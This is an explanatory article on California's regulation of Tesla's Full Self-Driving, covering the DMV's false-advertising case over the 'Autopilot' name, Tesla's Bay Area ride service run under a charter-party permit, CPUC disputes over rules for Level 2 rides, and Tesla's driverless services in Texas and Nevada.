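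One of the statements the DMV challenged was Tesla's claim about short and long distance trips with no action from the person in the driver's seat. The DMV used it as evidence that Tesla was exaggerating what its cars could do, while Widen and Koopman had used it as evidence that Tesla was designing a Level 4 system. Both could be right, since the statement might accurately describe Tesla's goal and still mislead a buyer about the car on sale.

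Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and had allowed them. The Center for Auto Safety (2019), a consumer group, had complained to the agency in a letter that Autopilot was only a Level 2 system and that Tesla was misleading consumers about it. The DMV had also been corresponding with Tesla about its technology since late 2019. This history does not affect whether the advertisements were accurate, though it may make a severe penalty look unfair.

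In June 2024, administrative law judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that the state should first have a chance to develop its evidence and present it at a hearing, but did not rule on whether the advertisements were misleading, according to California Insider's *Judge Rejects Tesla's Request to Dismiss California's Lawsuit Claiming False Advertising*. The hearing was due that September but did not take place until July 21 to 25, 2025. By then Tesla was also arguing that the proceeding violated its constitutional rights to a jury trial and to free speech, as the Daily Journal reported in *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025).

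Cases like this go to California's Office of Administrative Hearings, where a judge hears the evidence without a jury and proposes a decision. The DMV then decides whether to adopt it, so the agency that brought the accusations also has the final say before any appeal to the courts.

In a proposed decision issued on November 20, 2025, the judge concluded that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for driver-assistance features and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licenses for 30 days each. On December 16, the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) reported a delay of 90 days, but the DMV announced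 60.

Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the November 2023 filing. On February 17, 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) said this outcome was about as good as Tesla could have hoped for, but not a vindication.

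Tesla complied but asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argued that the DMV had shown no evidence that consumers were actually confused, and that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that they required supervision (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). No court ruling appears to have been reported as of early December 2026.

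Tesla customers in California have also sued the company over its self-driving promises. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let them sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Their case is separate from the DMV's and does not affect the DMV's order.

In 2022, California also passed SB 1398, written by Gonzalez, which prohibits carmakers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it makes the car autonomous. It took effect in 2023, after the DMV had begun its case. The law does not ban any particular product name, despite headlines such as Bishop's *Tesla can no longer use the term "FSD" (Full Self-Driving) in California* (2022). Tesla was still using "Full Self-Driving Capability" when the DMV made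 its November 2023 filing.

### Why the ruling left the permit question open

The advertising case was about whether Tesla's words matched what its cars could do when it sold them. To find the words misleading, the judge only had to establish that the cars could not drive themselves without supervision. That is true of both a finished Level 2 product and an unfinished Level 4 prototype, which would need a testing permit, so the ruling is compatible with both Tesla's classification and Smith's.

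The remedy did not affect the classification either, because Tesla could comply by changing its marketing without changing the software, the driver's role or its plans for FSD. One of Smith's arguments is harder to use now that the name includes "Supervised" and no longer suggests that the product is meant to drive alone. Tesla's defense in the advertising case was that it constantly tells drivers its systems are not autonomous, which is also consistent with its position that it needs no permit.

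The DMV could still decide that FSD is autonomous under the 2026 definition, which includes vehicles "designed with the goal" of reaching Levels 3 to 5. Tesla would presumably respond by quoting the DMV's statement that Tesla's cars cannot operate as autonomous vehicles. The DMV could reply that it was describing what the cars could do, while the new definition also covers what Tesla designed them to become.

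The DMV's choice of case also determined what it could regulate. In 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, because of how Cruise's cars behaved on the road. In the Tesla case, it threatened the company's licenses to build and sell cars over how the company described them. Even under a full suspension, which would have stopped Tesla's California sales for 30 days, existing owners could have kept using FSD.

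## The Bay Area ride service, 2025 to 2026

Because the DMV treated FSD as driver assistance, Tesla could use it in a paid ride service without an autonomous vehicle permit. The service began in the San Francisco Bay Area on July 31, 2025. A Tesla driver sits at the wheel and can turn on FSD (Supervised) during the trip.

Tesla runs the service under a charter-party carrier (TCP) permit from the CPUC, the kind that limousine companies hold for prearranged rides. It applied for the permit in November 2024 and received it in March 2025. On July 24, it notified the CPUC of its plans for the service. Tesla was telling regulators about human drivers while promoting "robotaxis" to investors, according to *Tesla Announced Human-Assisted Robotaxi Launch in San Francisco* (Ionescu, 2025), a summary of a Wired report.

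The CPUC responded with a public statement, which appears in ABC7's *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*. The agency said that TCP and AV permits were "distinct authorizations" and that Tesla could not carry the public in an AV "with or without a driver". It also used "robotaxi" to mean an AV, so in the CPUC's terms Tesla had no permission to run a robotaxi service in California.

The launch a week later complied with this rule because Tesla could carry passengers in any car that was not legally autonomous. Every car in the service met that condition as long as FSD counted as Level 2.

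### One ride under two sets of rules

During a booked ride across San Francisco, the car might make an unprotected left turn by itself while the person in the driver's seat watches for mistakes.

If the Bay Area service offers TCP rides with a Level 2 system engaged, Tesla needs only a TCP permit. It must include each car on the equipment list it files with the CPUC and register it as a commercial vehicle. Each car must pass a 19-point inspection before it enters service and then every 12 months or 50,000 miles. Tesla may charge a fare, and it does not have to report regularly to the DMV or the CPUC on what the software did.

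If the same car is legally an AV with a test driver, the company still needs the TCP permit, because the CPUC regulates AV services as charter-party carriers too. It must also get a testing permit from the DMV and then join one of the CPUC's AV programs. According to CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), the agency created two pilot programs in 2018, one for AVs with drivers and one for AVs without, and later added two matching programs for full deployment. A company that has only a DMV testing permit can join the pilot for AVs with drivers but cannot charge passengers. To collect fares, it needs a DMV deployment permit and a place in a CPUC deployment program.

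| | TCP ride with Level 2 engaged | Ride in a permitted AV with a test driver |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | TCP permit | TCP permit, DMV testing permit and CPUC pilot authorization |
| Fare | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Before the first passenger | Vehicle inspection | Vehicle inspection and an attestation covering 30 days of on-road experience in California |
| Passenger consent | No specific rule for Level 2 | The company must give the CPUC a notice and consent plan |
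| Regular data | None specific to the driving software | Trip and incident data to the CPUC, test data to the DMV |
| Federal crash reports | Required | Required |

An AV permit also gives the state a way to intervene. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV barred Waymo's AVs from California freeways in November 2026, calling the vehicles an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. When the DMV suspends a company's AV permit altogether, the company automatically loses its CPUC authority to carry passengers in AVs. Tesla's ride service does not depend on an AV permit, so the DMV cannot restrict it in this way.

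Electrek called this a "regulatory blind spot". That fairly describes the routine data, but the CPUC can still inspect a TCP carrier's records and ask it about particular trips.

### What Tesla's ride figures can show

In comments to the CPUC on October 31, 2025, Tesla (2025) reported that it had completed more than 40,000 rides in California, or roughly 430 a day. Drivers had engaged FSD (Supervised) at some point in almost all of them.

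Tesla had reported three incidents to NHTSA. In one, a customer opened a door into the path of a cyclist. In the other two, someone hit the Tesla from behind as it slowed, once for a yellow light and once for the car ahead. Tesla judged that FSD had not failed in any of the three, and it had received no notice of an injury, a death or major property damage.

These figures describe trained drivers and software working together, so they cannot show how safe FSD would be alone. A driver who brakes in time keeps the software's mistake out of the crash record. Suppose, for illustration, that one car's software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 999 out of 1,000 of them. The car will crash about once in a million miles. A second car, whose software makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles and whose driver catches nine out of ten, will have the same record. Without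 drivers, the first car would crash a hundred times as often as the second.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often drivers stepped in. Tesla's director of Autopilot software had used that measure with the DMV in 2021, but the October filing does not include it. The filing also omits total mileage and the share of each ride that FSD drove, so "at some point" could mean the whole trip or a few blocks.

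Tesla also said its customers had one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, including FSD, compared with a US average of one for every 702,000 miles. Drivers were supervising in these cars too, so the comparison has the same flaw as the ride figures. Tesla's figure also combines FSD with Autopilot, which people use heavily on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. The national average covers every kind of road and cars of every age. Tesla did not explain what counted as a crash in either figure.

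The ride service shows how much the definition matters. Three incidents would match the national average only if Tesla's cars had driven about 2.1 million miles, or more than 50 miles per ride, including empty driving between rides. The real distance was probably much shorter, so by this arithmetic the service did worse than the average American driver. That conclusion would be unfair to Tesla because the national crash figure may not include a door opening into a cyclist's path, but Tesla's favorable comparison has the same weakness.

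Tesla also compared favorably with Waymo during a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's driverless cars sent remote staff more requests to confirm that intersections were safe to cross than the staff could handle, and cars stopped in traffic. Tesla's rides all finished without interruption. In January, Tesla (2026) credited FSD's training and said the software treats dead traffic signals as four-way stops. The training may explain the result, but Tesla also said its drivers could override FSD at any time, and it did not report how often they did.

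### "Safety driver" or driver

In the same January filing, Tesla acknowledged that it lacked the permits to run autonomous rides in California. It also wrote that every ride had a "safety driver in the driver's seat". The AV industry and the CPUC, in its AV rules, use "safety driver" to mean someone who supervises an autonomous vehicle, but Tesla insisted that its cars were not autonomous.

On the March 24, 2026 episode of the podcast Driverless Digest, the host mentioned taking a paid Tesla "robotaxi" ride in San Francisco. Pat Tsen, the CPUC's deputy executive director for consumer policy, transportation and enforcement, replied, "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). The person at the wheel is legally the driver.

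In a report to shareholders on its robotaxi plans, Tesla noted that its driverless service in Austin was growing while its Bay Area cars still needed safety drivers, according to IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026). Describing the drivers as still needed suggests that Tesla regards them as temporary, but it does not change the classification.

Tsen also believed that Tesla had no DMV permit, but Tesla has long held one for testing with a driver. The mistake does not affect Tsen's main point, because Tesla does not run the ride service under that permit.

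The testing permit did give Tesla an alternative. CPUC (2018) proposed the first pilot program, which would let a company with both a TCP permit and a DMV testing permit add test AVs to its fleet. Tesla now has both permits, so it could have asked to run the service as an AV pilot with its drivers trained and registered as test drivers, but it would have had to give up fares and report its data.

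### The dispute over rules for Level 2 rides

Four weeks after Tesla's launch, the CPUC opened a rulemaking, R.25-08-013, to revise its rules for AV passenger services. The scope included driver assistance (CPUC, 2025), and Tesla's competitors used the proceeding to ask for new rules on Level 2 rides.

Waymo wanted carriers that use Level 2 systems to file the same quarterly reports as companies that deploy AVs with drivers. These reports cover the time, place and mileage of trips and identify the vehicles. AV companies must also give details of each collision and traffic citation. In its November reply, Tesla (2025) argued that Waymo's proposal would "conflate distinct technologies" and burden the CPUC with data of little value. Tesla pointed out that NHTSA already collects reports of serious crashes involving Level 2 cars. It also noted that Waymo accepted that a Level 2 car needs a driver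 ready to take over.

Tesla is right about the legal distinction, but quarterly reports would still have been useful. They would have supplied the mileage missing from Tesla's October filing, though not necessarily the number of times drivers stepped in. Waymo had a commercial interest in seeing a competitor take on the same paperwork.

Waymo also wanted carriers to notify passengers and get their consent before any trip in a car with a Level 2 system. Tesla supported advance notice. Its customers accept its terms when they sign up for the app, which tells them that the ride will use FSD. Tesla also thought drivers should respect a passenger's request at the start of a ride to drive manually, but it opposed any further consent requirement. In its February reply, Tesla (2026) argued that under the SAE levels the driver decides when to engage a Level 2 system. This argument is weak because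 the SAE levels divide the driving between a person and a machine and do not address what a carrier owes its passengers. Tesla's practical objection, that consent could be hard to get from some passengers with disabilities or limited English, was better.

The third dispute was about marketing. Uber asked the CPUC to regulate how carriers describe Level 2 cars, so that passengers would not mistake them for autonomous ones. Waymo proposed barring carriers from calling such a service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi".

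Tesla replied that California already prohibits misleading advertising and that the DMV can enforce the law. It first made this argument on November 17, 2025, three days before a judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses in the DMV's advertising case. That case supports Tesla's claim that the state can act, but the DMV took more than four years to reach a decision after opening its investigation. The decision also concerned the names of Tesla's software, not whether Tesla could call a ride service a robotaxi.

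Tesla also argued that rules on Level 2 marketing would exceed the CPUC's jurisdiction over AVs. This may be true, but the CPUC could probably impose such rules under its broad authority over all charter-party carriers, including Tesla. By February, Tesla was willing to accept "reasonable regulations" on driver training and notice to passengers if the CPUC considered them in a separate proceeding. The ride company Lyft also wanted Level 2 cars to stay outside the AV programs.

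Commissioner Matthew Baker issued a proposed decision on September 4, 2026, but it has no section on Level 2 systems. Its main terms concern permitted AVs:

- Companies in the driverless pilot could serve airports that agreed to it, if they updated their passenger safety plans.
- More companies would have to publish where and in what conditions their AVs operate.
- CPUC staff could restore a company's suspended authority after the DMV had restored its permit.

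Tesla had supported airport access and opposed mandatory publication of operating conditions, but neither change affects its TCP rides. According to the AI-generated article *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？* (驾驶美学, 2026), the CPUC unanimously adopted the airport rules on December 3. Baker's proposal keeps the proceeding open, so the CPUC could still consider Level 2 rides.

### Driverless service in Texas and Nevada

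Tesla describes its service in Texas differently. It told the CPUC in February 2026 that it had operated an "autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025, with remote operators in Austin and backup operators in the Bay Area. It has since started service in Dallas and Houston.

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By early September, Tesla put the total at 1 million miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

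Unsupervised miles are much better evidence about the software than the California rides, but there were few of them. By the rule of three, 380,000 miles without a notable incident shows with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most one per 127,000 miles. To show by the same method that its cars did better than the national average it had cited, Tesla would need to define "notable" and record about 2.1 million miles without a crash.

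Nevada gave Tesla a testing permit in September 2025. In June 2026, Tesla applied to put up to 5,000 robotaxis into service in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, within a year of starting. In August, the state approved a maximum of 5,000 cars.

None of this makes the Bay Area cars autonomous. Tesla could design a system to drive without a human driver on certain streets in Austin, with remote operators available, and still require a driver in San Francisco. The system would then be Level 4 in Austin and Level 2 in San Francisco, even in the same model of car. The software versions may also differ.

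The missing California permits also don't show that FSD could not drive there alone, because Tesla has not asked the DMV to approve it for that. The Texas service shows that Tesla intends its cars to drive themselves, but not whether the FSD feature in a Bay Area car is an unfinished version of the same system. That would matter under the DMV's 2026 definition, which takes design goals into account.

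### The service in December 2026

Tesla had not applied for any further DMV permit as of February 2026, and nobody appears to have reported an application since. According to *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), another AI-generated article, Tesla was still not on the CPUC's list of AV permit holders in early December. The same article reports that Tesla received permission to serve San José's airport in October 2025 and operates there under its TCP permit. Waymo, by contrast, was authorized to run paid driverless rides there.

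The current size of the Bay Area service is unclear. Tesla does not appear to have published the number of cars it uses, or a California ride count since the 40,000 it reported in October 2025. The CPUC should know how many cars Tesla has registered, because every TCP carrier must file an equipment list. But Tesla does not have to send the agency the quarterly trip data that would show how much those cars drive.
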